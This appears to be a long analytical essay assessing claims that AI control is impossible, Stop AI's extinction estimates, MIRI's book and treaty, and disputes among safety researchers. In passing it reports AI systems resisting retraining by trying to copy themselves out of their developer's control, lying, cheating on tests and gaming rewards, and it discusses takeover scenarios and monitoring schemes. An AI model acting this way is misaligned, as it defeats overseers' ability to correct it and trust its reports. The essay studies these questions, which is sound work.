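The article predicts that AI will soon match people at most mental tasks and then build smarter AI faster than people could. Superintelligence would follow "essentially overnight". Governments and companies were already working on safety, through a White House order, an international declaration and OpenAI's research programme, but Hunt argues that none of this can succeed. Hunt writes that "we now know there is no solution" to the control problem, and cites Yampolskiy's 2022 paper as the reason. On this argument, people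 cannot understand or predict even today's systems, so any safety measure will be only probabilistic, and a superintelligence will find any gap that remains. All efforts to make AI safer therefore "amount to enabling irresponsible development", because they encourage developers to carry on, believing that somebody will find the answer in time.

Hunt asked Jan Leike, then head of AI safety at OpenAI, about the demand for near-perfect safety. Leike answered that nothing in the real world is perfect but some things are good enough, and that what counts as good enough would depend on how the technology developed. When Hunt asked what would happen if AI suddenly became superintelligent before anyone had strong solutions, Leike said, "You already know the answer to this question."

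Hunt also reports a friendly argument with Yampolskiy, who agreed that solutions could only be probabilistic but thought they might still be better than nothing. Yampolskiy guessed that research might raise the chance of aligned and controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%. Hunt thought the increase was more likely to be from one in a trillion to two in a trillion, and Yampolskiy replied that this still meant there was a chance.

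Research doubles the chance of success in both versions. But with eight billion people alive, one extra percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, while one extra chance in a trillion would save less than a hundredth of a life. If Yampolskiy's guess is anywhere near right, safety research is among the most valuable work anyone can do. Hunt's figure would make the research almost worthless, but the article gives no calculation to support that figure. A 1% chance of success would also mean that alignment is very difficult but not impossible.

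The magazine's version of the claim was stronger than the original, much as the press release's version of the 2021 theorem had been. "Cannot be fully controlled" became "no solution", and a call for more safety research became a headline that such research "only" enables the danger. Yampolskiy had already come close to "no solution" in his own conclusion. Hunt added the claim about safety research, but also reported that Yampolskiy disagreed with it.

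In the article, Hunt asks only for a global pause on the most advanced models while people discuss AI safety. This is a surprisingly mild demand, because a pause for debate can't produce a solution if none will ever exist.

### From partial bans to a permanent one

Yampolskiy now asks for more than Hunt did. In June 2026 he told the cosmologist Brian Keating, in the Into the Impossible episode *Roman Yampolskiy*, that he wanted a pause on the most advanced models until someone solves control. If he is right, he said, the pause becomes a permanent ban, and if he is wrong he will be very happy. By 1 September he was telling the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), "A pause is not enough. It has to be a permanent ban." He still wants narrow AI, which he thinks could cure diseases and bring most of the economic benefits.

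A listener who thinks Yampolskiy is probably wrong can still support the June proposal, since it does little harm if somebody soon finds a solution. The September proposal appeals only to listeners who already accept that nobody will ever find one, or who don't want superintelligence even if it is safe.

His estimates of the danger are also far above others. Info-Tech Research Group introduced him as believing that superintelligence has a more than 99% chance of killing everyone within a hundred years, and IBTimes UK's *Artificial Intelligence Carries 99.9% Extinction Chance, University Safety Expert Warns* (2026) put his figure at 99.9%. The 2022 paper does not support such a number, because it allows that people could lose control of AI and still survive.

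The 99.9% figure is also awkward for a campaign because it can be read two ways. If it is the chance of extinction whatever governments do, then there is only a 0.1% chance that a ban, luck or anything else prevents extinction, and a legislator may wonder why a ban is worth the trouble. If it is the chance of extinction once somebody builds a superintelligence, it is a strong argument for a ban. Campaigners who quote the figure should say which they mean. The editor's notes to an interview on Triggernometry (2026) make the problem worse by describing Yampolskiy as believing that humanity has already lost the battle for control, and by listing bans among the measures that hardly work.

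Yampolskiy has become less enthusiastic about safety research but does not dismiss it. In September he joked that experts always say they could solve the problem with a bigger grant, and said that some people "get paid really well to keep working on it". He also said that confining AI systems makes them safer and "buys you time", and that he is trying to publish more impossibility proofs.

### Does "impossible" mean "pointless"?

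Hunt's conclusion needs the extra premise that imperfect safety is worth nothing. Yampolskiy sometimes appears to accept it. The 2022 paper says that for existential risks "there is no such thing as partial safety". In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he compared controlling superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine", as impossible as a perpetual motion machine.

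Suppose, though, that an AI system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance of avoiding one for a century is then about 37%. If research cuts the yearly risk to 0.1%, that chance rises to about 90%. A catastrophe is eventually certain in both cases, as Yampolskiy says, but almost anyone would prefer the second. And failure isn't always inevitable just because safety can't be guaranteed. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total risk over all future years is below 2%.

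Yampolskiy would reply that the risk will rise as AI improves itself, and Hunt that it will rise overnight. If they are right, research alone won't be enough, but that is a reason to combine it with a halt. The halt would stop AI from becoming more capable while research made existing systems safer. Most proposals for a halt would leave those systems in use, so somebody would still have to look after them.

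Research also produces evidence of danger, which campaigners need more than anyone. In September, Yampolskiy cited safety tests and the attack on Hugging Face as evidence that AI escapes its constraints. A year after MIRI's book came out, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) noted in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the public learned from METR's investigation that the incidents were much worse than the first announcements had implied. Without outside researchers, people would have had to rely on the company's account.

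Experiments can reveal such behaviour before it does any damage. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues led Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to believe that further training would change its values. In one setting, when it had the chance, the model tried to copy itself out of the company's control 35% to 80% of the time, compared with 0.5% when it had no information about the new training. A legislator who doubts that an AI would ever resist its makers would find this result much harder to dismiss than a paradox.

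Proving that alignment is impossible is also safety research. In his paper, Yampolskiy quotes another researcher as saying that even this result would help, because nobody wants to build an unaligned system, and governments and companies would find it easier to agree not to build one. If safety research stopped on the grounds that alignment is probably impossible, fewer people would be working on a proof.

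### A better argument against alignment work

Some safety research could still do more harm than good, because it might reassure the public too soon or help companies build dangerous systems faster. Nielsen (2025) makes this case in *ASI existential risk* without claiming that alignment is impossible.

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, worries less about AI escaping control than about the power it will give people. A superintelligence that understands nature deeply enough to cure diseases could also help somebody design a virus that kills most of humanity. Developers can train it to refuse, but others can undo that training. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that for a few hundred dollars he could make an openly available model much more helpful in producing pandemic agents. Armies, criminals and rival companies may also build superintelligences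 that do what they want, even if one company aligns its own.

Alignment research makes AI easier to sell. Nielsen's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, but this technique made ChatGPT polite enough for the public, governments and the media to accept. ChatGPT's success then helped start a race to build superintelligence. Nielsen expects later techniques to have the same effect. He believes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made a catastrophe more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong.

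This is a stronger argument than Hunt's, because it would still hold even if someone discovered a perfect alignment method. But it doesn't apply equally to all safety research. Nielsen suggests that researchers ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or improves the rest of society's ability to govern AI and defend itself. Making a chatbot more pleasant to use mainly helps the company. An independent investigation of an incident mainly helps the public, though the company may also learn from it. Nielsen doesn't estimate how much alignment work has sped up AI, or weigh that against the accidents it has prevented, so the overall effect is uncertain.

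Research can also reassure people who ought to be alarmed. Yampolskiy complained in September that testers find models lying, cheating and trying to escape, and that companies release them anyway. He asked, "What's the point?" If companies are free to ignore the results, the tests may mostly make a release look responsible. The obvious remedy is a law against releasing models that fail the tests, and such a law would need more testing.

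In his essay, Nielsen also thinks that the focus on AI escaping human control has led many people to dismiss the danger altogether, because they can't imagine a machine doing that. The impossibility claim is entirely about control, so campaigners who lead with it start with the part these people find hardest to believe. They may find it easier to imagine a terrorist using a very capable AI assistant.

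### The same premise without a ban

Other writers accept that perfect control is impossible but don't call for a ban. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider repeats the "Disobey!" paradox and the 2021 theorem, and concludes that people should stop pursuing complete control. Haider says they should instead spend the money on monitoring AI systems, keeping humans involved in decisions and catching harmful behaviour early, and should accept a small rate of error. Haider hopes the warning might stop developers from rushing, but most of the advice is for a world in which they build superintelligence anyway.

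Haider's recommendation is sensible for most technologies. Airlines and hospitals, for example, also manage risks they can't eliminate, but they can learn from their accidents, which may not be possible with a superintelligence. The recommendation works only if monitoring can make the risk small enough, and the impossibility results don't show whether it can.

In *Against Coercion* (2026), Maria Sekatskaya, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum and the University of Cologne, argues that people cannot permanently control a faster and more intelligent agent, because they would have to anticipate everything it might do to resist. Sekatskaya also argues that trying to force it to share human values will only teach it to deceive them, and cites experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues as evidence that this has begun. But Sekatskaya sees control as only one route to alignment and proposes another,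 a social contract in which people and AI systems treat each other as rational partners and cooperate because both sides benefit.

Such a contract may be hard to keep. People usually honour agreements partly because they need each other or fear the consequences of cheating, and a superintelligence might soon neither need nor fear people. Still, if Sekatskaya is right that alignment is possible without control, the impossibility of control is an argument for treating AI differently, but not necessarily for refusing to build it.

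Someone can therefore accept almost everything Yampolskiy says about control and still oppose a halt. To get from his premise to a ban, a campaigner must also show that the risk would remain too high even with careful management, and that governments can stop superintelligence from being built. Yampolskiy responds to the second point that "not doing things is very easy". That may be true for one person, but a government also has to stop everyone else from building it.

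## Stop AI's certainty of extinction and how safety researchers reacted

Yampolskiy argues in papers and on podcasts that nobody can control a superintelligence. Stop AI makes a similar argument at the front doors of AI companies. Two former PauseAI activists founded the group in 2024. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American branch, told Goldman (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026) that she had thrown them out because they wanted to break the law in their protests.

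In October 2024, Stop AI announced that its members would sit in front of OpenAI's gate in San Francisco, return after each arrest, and argue in court that they had acted to prevent a greater harm. In the same announcement, the group said experts estimated a 14% to 30% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would cause human extinction, and put its own estimate at more than 99%.

Stop AI uses OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a lower bar than superintelligence, so the group's claim was even bolder than Yampolskiy's. In July 2025 the group suggested that OpenAI's o3 model might already qualify as AGI. Companies have released much stronger models since, and humanity has not gone extinct. This gives opponents an easy reply, though it doesn't refute a claim about what will happen eventually.

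### From "cannot be proved safe" to "almost certainly lethal"

The announcement based its 99% figure on the claim that nobody can prove, by experiment or mathematics, that an AGI will never want something that leads to human extinction. This is claim (b), which doesn't establish how likely extinction is. Remmelt Ellen, one of the organisers, admitted in a commentary on the announcement that the inference was "a reasoning leap".

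The same reasoning would equally support the opposite conclusion, because nobody can prove that an AGI will eventually develop a lethal goal either. If the lack of a proof of safety made extinction 99% likely, the lack of a proof of danger would make survival 99% likely, and they can't both be true.

Ellen tried to fill the gap with further arguments. One is that complex machines eventually fail in ways their designers didn't expect, so an AGI that lasts long enough will too, and at some point the total risk of extinction passes 99%. This is correct if the risk stays the same every year. Passing 99% takes about 460 years at a risk of 1% a year, and about 4.6 million years at one in a million a year. By the same reasoning, asteroids will almost certainly kill everyone eventually. But a voter who hears "99%" will probably think of their own lifetime or their children's, and the argument doesn't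 show that the risk is that high so soon.

The argument also needs a reason why people wouldn't reduce the risk as they went along. One reader pointed out that chip factories are full of automated systems whose failures don't build up until everyone inside is dead, because people and machines notice and correct errors. Ellen replied that factories stay fairly safe partly because they need living workers and suppliers. An AGI that could mine, build and repair everything it needed would no longer depend on people, and only deliberate control would keep them safe.

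People are safer around a system that needs them, and an AGI might not need them. This is the most persuasive part of the case, but losing one protection doesn't make death almost certain, so Ellen also has to show that deliberate control would fail.

Ellen's argument for this is based on evolution. Machines can tolerate temperatures and chemicals that would kill people, and making machines often requires such conditions. The parts and programs that are copied most will become the most common. Over time, Ellen argues, the whole system will therefore change the world to suit machines, whatever goals its makers gave it. The same reader answered that people can influence what gets copied, for example by designing AI systems with better motives and building institutions that reward cooperation. If those measures have even a 5% chance of working, the 99% figure is too high.

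Ellen thinks they have almost no chance, because a system's possible effects multiply faster than any controller can track them. Ten parts form 45 pairs that might interact, and 1,000 form 499,500. But a controller doesn't always need to track the parts. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without tracking any of its roughly 10^27 air molecules, because temperature depends only on their average behaviour.

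The disagreement is therefore about whether the effects that could kill people behave like temperature. Ellen and his collaborators have a "hashiness" model for studying this. A hash function is a calculation in which changing one letter of the input scrambles the entire output, so nobody can guess the result without running it. A controller could often tell lethal actions from harmless ones in advance if an AGI's effects on the world were more like temperature, but not if they were like a hash function's output. The 99% figure assumes that the answer is already known. Ellen also cites Yampolskiy's list of limits, but most of them rule out only perfect control.

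### Could anything pass the test?

By July 2025, Stop AI had dropped the 99% figure from its press release. The group now cited an estimate of 19% from a survey of AI researchers and said that developers bore the burden of proving "absolute safety". Its argument for never building AGI was now just that no experiment could prove such safety.

This is an improvement because it no longer depends on a forecast, but no technology could pass the test. By a statistical rule of thumb, if something has worked n times without failing, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. So 1,000 years of operation without an accident would show that the risk is probably below 0.3% a year. A longer record would lower that limit, but never to zero. Aspirin and lifts would fail Stop AI's test, and so would a ban on AGI, because nobody can prove that the world will never face a pandemic that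 only an AGI could have stopped.

Stop AI can fairly reply that lifts can't kill everybody. That justifies a much stricter standard for AGI, but the standard can still be a numerical limit. Suppose a government required the risk of catastrophe to be below one in a million per year. Trial and error alone couldn't show that an AGI met even this standard. It would take about three million years of operation without a catastrophe, or 3,000 years with a thousand independent copies, and the trial itself could cause a catastrophe.

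Other evidence can sometimes rule out a catastrophe. When some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, physicists pointed out that cosmic rays had been causing more violent collisions for billions of years without destroying the planet. There is no similar natural evidence for AGI, so a developer would have to understand the system well enough to explain why it won't cause a catastrophe, which no developer can do today.

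Stop AI could say that nobody has evidence that the risk is acceptably low, and that nobody should build AGI until somebody does. This is claim (d) with a strict standard attached. It would be enough to block AGI now, and a company couldn't answer it by talking about aspirin. But the group would have to stop saying "never", because such evidence might one day exist.

### What sympathisers said about the figure

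Several people who shared the group's fears criticised the October announcement. One warned that the 99% figure, printed in bold with a red highlight, was all anyone would see. Readers would then look up expert opinion and find that only a small minority believed the figure, even among experts worried about AI. This critic contrasted the group with climate protesters, who can point to a large body of scientific work. Another wrote that even Stop AI's natural allies in PauseAI would have to say that they broadly agreed with the group but did not think extinction was certain.

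Another person doubted that expert opinion matters so much. They argued that climate science gives little support to the idea that warming will wipe out humanity, but that this hasn't stopped climate activists who talk about extinction. They also hadn't seen much evidence that the public checks what experts think. The critic replied that climate protesters mostly don't base their case on human extinction, and the two then disagreed about whether Extinction Rebellion does.

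Neither side offered any data, and they may have been thinking of different audiences. Few voters will look up a survey of AI researchers, but a legislator's staff might, and an AI company's lobbyists certainly will. The announcement itself included the experts' much lower estimates, so nobody had to look them up.

Ellen broadly agreed with the criticism of the text and objected to the 14% to 30% range because it mixed different kinds of average and took its upper end from a small survey with self-selected respondents. He preferred to examine people's reasoning rather than collect their guesses. That is sensible, but "more than 99%" is also a guess unless the reasoning behind it is sound.

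### What AI researchers believe

Stop AI's 19% comes from the largest survey of AI researchers' views, run by the research group AI Impacts, in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 published authors. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), roughly 40% of respondents gave catastrophic outcomes a chance above 10%, so most put it at 10% or less.

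If the average is 19%, at most about one respondent in five can have answered 99%, and only if everyone else answered zero. The odds of extinction are about 1 to 4 at 19% and 99 to 1 at 99%, so to move a typical researcher from one to the other, a campaigner would need evidence about 400 times as likely to appear if AGI is lethal as if it isn't.

Field also surveyed 111 AI experts about what underlies their views. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average for each group.

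| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

Most academics and engineers think catastrophic risks deserve attention, but on average they lean towards thinking that people exaggerate them. A campaigner who opens with 99% certainty of extinction confirms that suspicion. Even the safety researchers Field surveyed mostly chose "eventually, but not soon" for when people should build AGI, although "never" was an option.

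These figures are rough. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and only about ten of those who replied were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. Both surveys also predate the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which may have made researchers more worried. But sampling error can't explain a gap this wide, and Field uses Yampolskiy's 99% as one extreme of the debate and the AI researcher Yann LeCun's estimate of effectively zero as the other.

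Most researchers could be wrong, and many have never looked closely at the question. In Field's survey, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. Explaining them might therefore change some minds, though the link may instead exist because worried people read more about the subject. A campaigner who believes there is a 99% chance of extinction can try to persuade researchers, but can't claim their support in the meantime.

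### The AI Safety Camp

Ellen also helped run AI Safety Camp, a part-time online programme where newcomers try out safety research. In January 2024, 130 people were working on 26 projects there, but the organisers had no money left and warned that it might be the last camp. According to the discussion under their appeal, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (2024), Ellen believed alignment was impossible and accepted only projects that aimed to stop AI progress. His co-organiser, Linda Linsefors, thought alignment was probably possible and accepted most of the projects. Each could admit a project without the other's approval.

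A critic suggested that funders might have had good reasons to turn the camp down, since recent camps had produced few papers, a rival programme had become more prestigious, and the camp had paid for its own evaluation. The critic also objected that Ellen kept sharing essays by Forrest Landry, who argues that AGI cannot stay safe in the long run. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, had said that most scientists would probably dismiss one of these essays. A donor who had given the camp €5,000 agreed that the essays were poor, but said the camp had been excellent when they took part, even though Ellen was already posting such material then.

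The camp found enough money to continue, but by December 2024 it was asking for more. Remmelt, Linsefors and Kralisch (2024), in *Funding Case*, set a minimum of $15,000 for a reduced version and $40,000 for a full programme of 25 projects. This time, people explicitly gave Ellen's views as a reason for refusing. One former participant declined to support the camp because of Ellen's campaigns against AI art and for stopping AI. A potential donor said they would have considered filling the whole gap if Ellen had not been involved. The same person would advise others not to take part, and reported hearing three or four conversations in which people hesitated for the same reason.

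The critics had different complaints, which don't show that the camp lost its money because it believed alignment was impossible. The former participant objected to the activism itself. The potential donor called "stop AI" "pretty reasonable and good", but complained that Ellen's arguments made no sense, that he made false statements with great confidence, and that he reacted badly when people tried to explain the problems. Another researcher, who had debated the argument with him at length, said Ellen had engaged energetically and in good faith, but found the argument unconvincing and felt unable to get through to him.

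Some causes may also have had nothing to do with the impossibility claim. In *Funding case*, an appeal for the previous camp, Ellen wrote that he hadn't helped matters by publicly criticising Open Philanthropy, a major funder of safety research, for supporting AI companies. The doubts about the camp's publications and evaluation would have remained whatever he believed.

So the episode is weak evidence that safety researchers punish people for wanting to stop AI, and better evidence that they punish people for making arguments the researchers find unconvincing. It also harmed people who had never made the argument. Linsefors said that Ellen had accepted no project that she would have rejected, and most participants were working on projects Linsefors had chosen. A campaigner who overstates the case can therefore damage safety research without persuading anyone to abandon it.

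Ellen replied that his critics should point to the step in his argument that was wrong. He thought they were judging the argument by its unfamiliar style. He said he had never claimed to have a mathematical proof, only formal reasoning in a different notation. But he accepted that he shouldn't have shared some of the essays, because they were unpolished and explained the reasoning badly.

He also pointed out that others took the argument seriously. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had granted Landry $170,000, and Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-term future, had discussed the argument with him for hours. The plan for *Formalize the hashiness model of AGI uncontainability* was to turn the reasoning into a mathematical proof, with Sandberg helping to find methods and check the result. AI Safety Camp later put the project's grants at $305,000. The grants and Sandberg's involvement show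 that some serious people thought the argument was worth examining, but they don't show that it is correct. According to the project description, even Sandberg needed eight hours of conversation to grasp the model, so a busy researcher who gave up after one essay was not necessarily being unfair.

One sceptic who read the proposal expected the project to prove something true but only slightly relevant, because its assumptions would be too strong to hold for real AI systems. A formal version would still be a real advance, because critics could say exactly which assumption they rejected.

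Ellen's favourite precedent is the CAP theorem, a result about databases spread over several computers. When the connection between the computers breaks, such a database can't both answer every request and guarantee that each answer is up to date. Computer scientists disputed this for a while, then accepted it. They kept building databases, but decided in each case which failure they could live with and designed for it. To justify a ban with a similar theorem about AGI, a campaigner would also need to show that every possible failure was intolerable.

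### The group since 2025

Goldman reports that in November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place, after callers told police that a Stop AI co-founder was threatening to murder people at OpenAI's offices. He had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. He then disappeared and was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says that it removed both founders in 2025 and has always been committed to nonviolence.

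In April 2026, someone tried to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised both groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups and warned that ignoring their concerns can breed resentment. Weiss-Blatt's criticism also applies to PauseAI, which accepts that alignment may be possible, so a campaign would not avoid it just by dropping the impossibility claim.

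In February 2025, Stop AI members chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's offices and sat down in front of it. KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group’s criminal trial* notes that the offices were closed that day, a Saturday. One of the protesters, Wynd Kaufmyn, planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, testified on her side. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that the jury convicted her on all four counts in 2026 and the judge sentenced her to two weeks in jail.

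We can't tell from the verdict whether the jurors believed that AI could kill everyone, because a juror could accept the danger and still doubt that padlocking an empty office would prevent it. The necessity argument also depends on urgency. The protesters told passers-by that the threat was imminent, but the group's best argument for the 99% figure is about what happens eventually, which might take centuries.

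Kaufmyn now wants to persuade the city's elected supervisors instead of AI executives. Stop AI is starting with few supporters. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported that about 20 members attended a press conference before the trial, and that Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet there. PauseAI's march in London drew more than 300 people, but marching required much less commitment because nobody had to risk arrest.

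## "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies": near-certainty without impossibility

In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an instant bestseller that brought a forecast about as bleak as Stop AI's to a far larger audience. A year later, Yudkowsky and colleagues recalled praise from people as different as Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and noted that Representative Brad Sherman had held the book up in Congress.

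Yudkowsky once told a newspaper columnist that the columnist had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. But he and Soares, MIRI's president, don't claim that alignment is impossible. They predict that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI. This is claim (c), that present methods will not work in the time available, and the book is its strongest and best-known statement.

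### Why present methods would fail

Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI systems as "grown, not crafted" because the systems get their aims from training. They expect training to produce systems that act as if they want things, in the way that a chess program acts as if it wants to keep its queen. But the aims a system acquires may differ from what its trainers rewarded. Similarly, evolution favoured people who survived and had children, but it produced people who love ice cream and use contraception.

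*IABIED Book Review*, a long LessWrong post, adds a real example that the book leaves out. Researchers trained an AI to play a video game, rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI still ran to the end and rarely collected it. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" had earned the same reward during training, so training could not favor one goal over the other.

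Yudkowsky and Soares think the same kind of mistake in a superintelligence would be fatal, because almost no goal is best achieved by keeping people alive. They also think people would lose a fight against it, as a cavalry regiment from 1825 would lose to a modern army.

Engineers normally find mistakes by testing, but they can safely test only an AI that is too weak to kill everyone. Their methods then have to work on an AI that is strong enough to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares call this gap between "before" and "after" the central difficulty, because if the methods fail on the stronger AI, nobody is left to try again. They compare alignment to building a space probe, whose defects often appear only after launch.

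*IABIED Book Review* uses a lottery to explain how someone can be so confident of the outcome while admitting that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would want. A person who has no idea which number will win can still be almost sure that their own ticket will lose. The comparison works if safe goals are as rare among the results of training as winning tickets are in a lottery. But training is not a random draw, because engineers choose the examples and keep correcting the system. The dispute is about how much their choices and corrections improve the odds of safe goals.

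### A textbook from the future

Before the book, Yudkowsky had said that none of his argument was about what is "impossible in principle". He thought that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that turned out to work, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

Yudkowsky took an example from the history of neural networks of a simple idea that the field needed decades to adopt. Each layer of a network applies a simple function to its numbers before passing them to the next layer. For decades most researchers used an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. Its slope is never more than 1/4, so a training signal that travels back through ten layers can shrink by a factor of about a million (4^10). The modern replacement turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its slope for positive numbers is 1,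 so the signal doesn't shrink in this way. Yudkowsky fears that people will build a superintelligence before they have found comparable improvements to their alignment methods.

He also sets a much lower standard than Stop AI. He would accept an AI that could carry out a task big enough to stop anyone else building a dangerous one, as long as it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not require a proof, or an AI that shares human values exactly. The replies to the 2021 theorem therefore don't rebut his argument. He can agree that engineers could in theory verify a particular system and still predict that they won't do so in time.

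### A treaty against "premature" superintelligence

MIRI's draft treaty follows the same reasoning. Scher and colleagues want to prevent the "premature" creation of superintelligence, and they describe what might end the halt. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems over many years, and experts would have to agree that the methods work for a superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls against misuse and a globally monitored project to build superintelligence. MIRI states in its 2024 communications strategy that it would be "tragic" if people never built smarter-than-human systems, which is the outcome Yampolskiy's permanent ban would require.

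The halt could still last for decades. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want a treaty that can last much longer because nobody knows how hard alignment is. If it turns out to be easy, governments can end the halt early. Scher and colleagues also expect governments to need years to address other problems, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power.

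A halt this long has to cover research as well as computer chips. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to train an AI of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After ten years at that rate, the same AI would need about 59,000 times fewer operations (3^10). The treaty's limit of 10^24 operations would then allow systems that would have needed about 6 × 10^28 when the halt began.

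The condition about a record of success is hard to reconcile with the book. If good behaviour in weak systems is little evidence of how a superintelligence would behave, then so are years of success during a halt, when nobody may train a strong system. Taken to its limit, the argument that we get only one try would make the halt permanent.

Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a good enough understanding makes up for missing tests. NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, in 1976, succeeded partly because engineers could calculate what they couldn't try out on Earth. Alignment researchers might one day do something similar. But the draft doesn't describe what that understanding would look like, and without a description, governments may be unable to agree on when to lift the ban.

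### Letting AI do the research

Decades may be unnecessary if AI can do the alignment research. OpenAI once had a team working towards this, and Anthropic still does.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve the problem "would itself be too smart, too dangerous, and would not be trustworthy". An AI no smarter than people would be no more able to solve it than people are. They accept that AI could help researchers see what is happening inside other systems, but point out that this wouldn't fix the problems researchers found. Scher and colleagues, less categorically, allow that the plan might work if companies worked it out in detail and became far more cautious, but call it an irresponsible gamble.

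The post *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* offers a more hopeful version. In this scenario, developers have AI agents that reliably follow instructions on research projects that would take a human expert 12 months. They ask these agents to build a successor that can be trusted with 24-month projects. The agents can check the successor by pooling their work, or by asking it questions about past events that only the agents know the answers to. The successor then builds the next system, and so on, so no system has to align one much smarter than itself. Ten thousand copies of a good researcher working at ten times human speed would do 100,000 years of work in a year.

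Several readers objected that the first step assumes a solution to alignment. One pointed out that Claude still cheated on hour-long programming tasks. A simple check can catch an AI that has tampered with a program's tests, but nobody has a similar check for whether alignment research is sound. Another reader recalled an early experiment in which a simulated hand earned its reward by only appearing to hold a ball, because the human graders couldn't tell the difference. An AI might similarly learn to produce safety arguments that only look right.

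The plan also has to work at every step. If each generation has a 99% chance of producing a trustworthy successor, the chance that 50 generations in a row succeed is about 61%. With a 99.9% chance each time, it is about 95%. Nobody knows the real figure, or how often a later system would repair an earlier one's mistake. The compounding risk makes the plan look dangerous, but it doesn't justify near-certainty that the plan would fail.

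### Why MIRI chose bluntness

Several people advised MIRI's communications manager that the organisation should be more diplomatic and build credibility before saying anything strange. MIRI rejected the advice, arguing that many other groups were already seeking compromises and that people in those groups often agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public. It also thought audiences were tired of political language and knew when someone was manipulating them.

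MIRI's main reason was that it wants governments to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and it believes legislators will pass laws that strong only if they understand that the alternative would kill everyone, including their own children. It accepted that people might ignore it or stop inviting it to meetings in the short term, and it did not expect to convince most recognised AI experts. Just before the book came out, Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that some people might be put off, but that someone had to say what was happening "and then see how the world responds".

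The argument about the size of the request fits poorly with MIRI's own treaty. If a 10% chance of extinction is reason enough for a halt, as Scher and colleagues argue, campaigners don't need to convince anyone that extinction is almost certain. MIRI could reply that a 10% chance justifies a halt but that people act only when they are sure. That may be true, but the strategy gives no evidence for it.

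Honesty is a better defence. If Yudkowsky and Soares believe that disaster is almost certain, they would mislead people by giving 10% as their own estimate, and would lose more trust if found out. But they can give their own estimate and then the range of expert opinion, as the treaty does. A legislator who rejects their estimate may still act on that range.

### Does the confidence cost credibility?

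*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* complains that MIRI's overconfidence has "reduced the credibility of the issue". Its author thinks an AI takeover is plausible, but that the book's arguments are consistent with any probability of one from 10% to 90%. The post gives no evidence that anyone now takes the danger less seriously because of MIRI. The book's sales and famous admirers are not strong evidence against the complaint, because they reflect attention more than trust.

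Kraus (2025) criticizes the book in more detail in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal and security publication Lawfare. Kraus thinks the book doesn't settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds a superintelligence.

On alignment, Kraus notes that evolution had no engineers who could stop the process, run clever tests and change course. On whether an AI could defeat humanity, Kraus suggests that companies could use cheaper AI systems to watch a stronger one's outputs and memory for signs of plotting. By the time a superintelligence appears, there may also be billions of other capable AI agents, and some might oppose it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that these agents could cooperate with each other and leave people out, since nobody would know how to keep the agents on our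 side either.

Kraus's third question concerns the book's story about a fictional AI called Sable. Sable's makers do no serious safety testing, intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers, and nobody suspects that an AI started the resulting plague. Kraus finds this implausible and expects job losses, scams and other visible trouble to alarm people well before then. The events of 2026 support both sides, since outside investigators exposed how serious the attack on Hugging Face was, but only weeks later.

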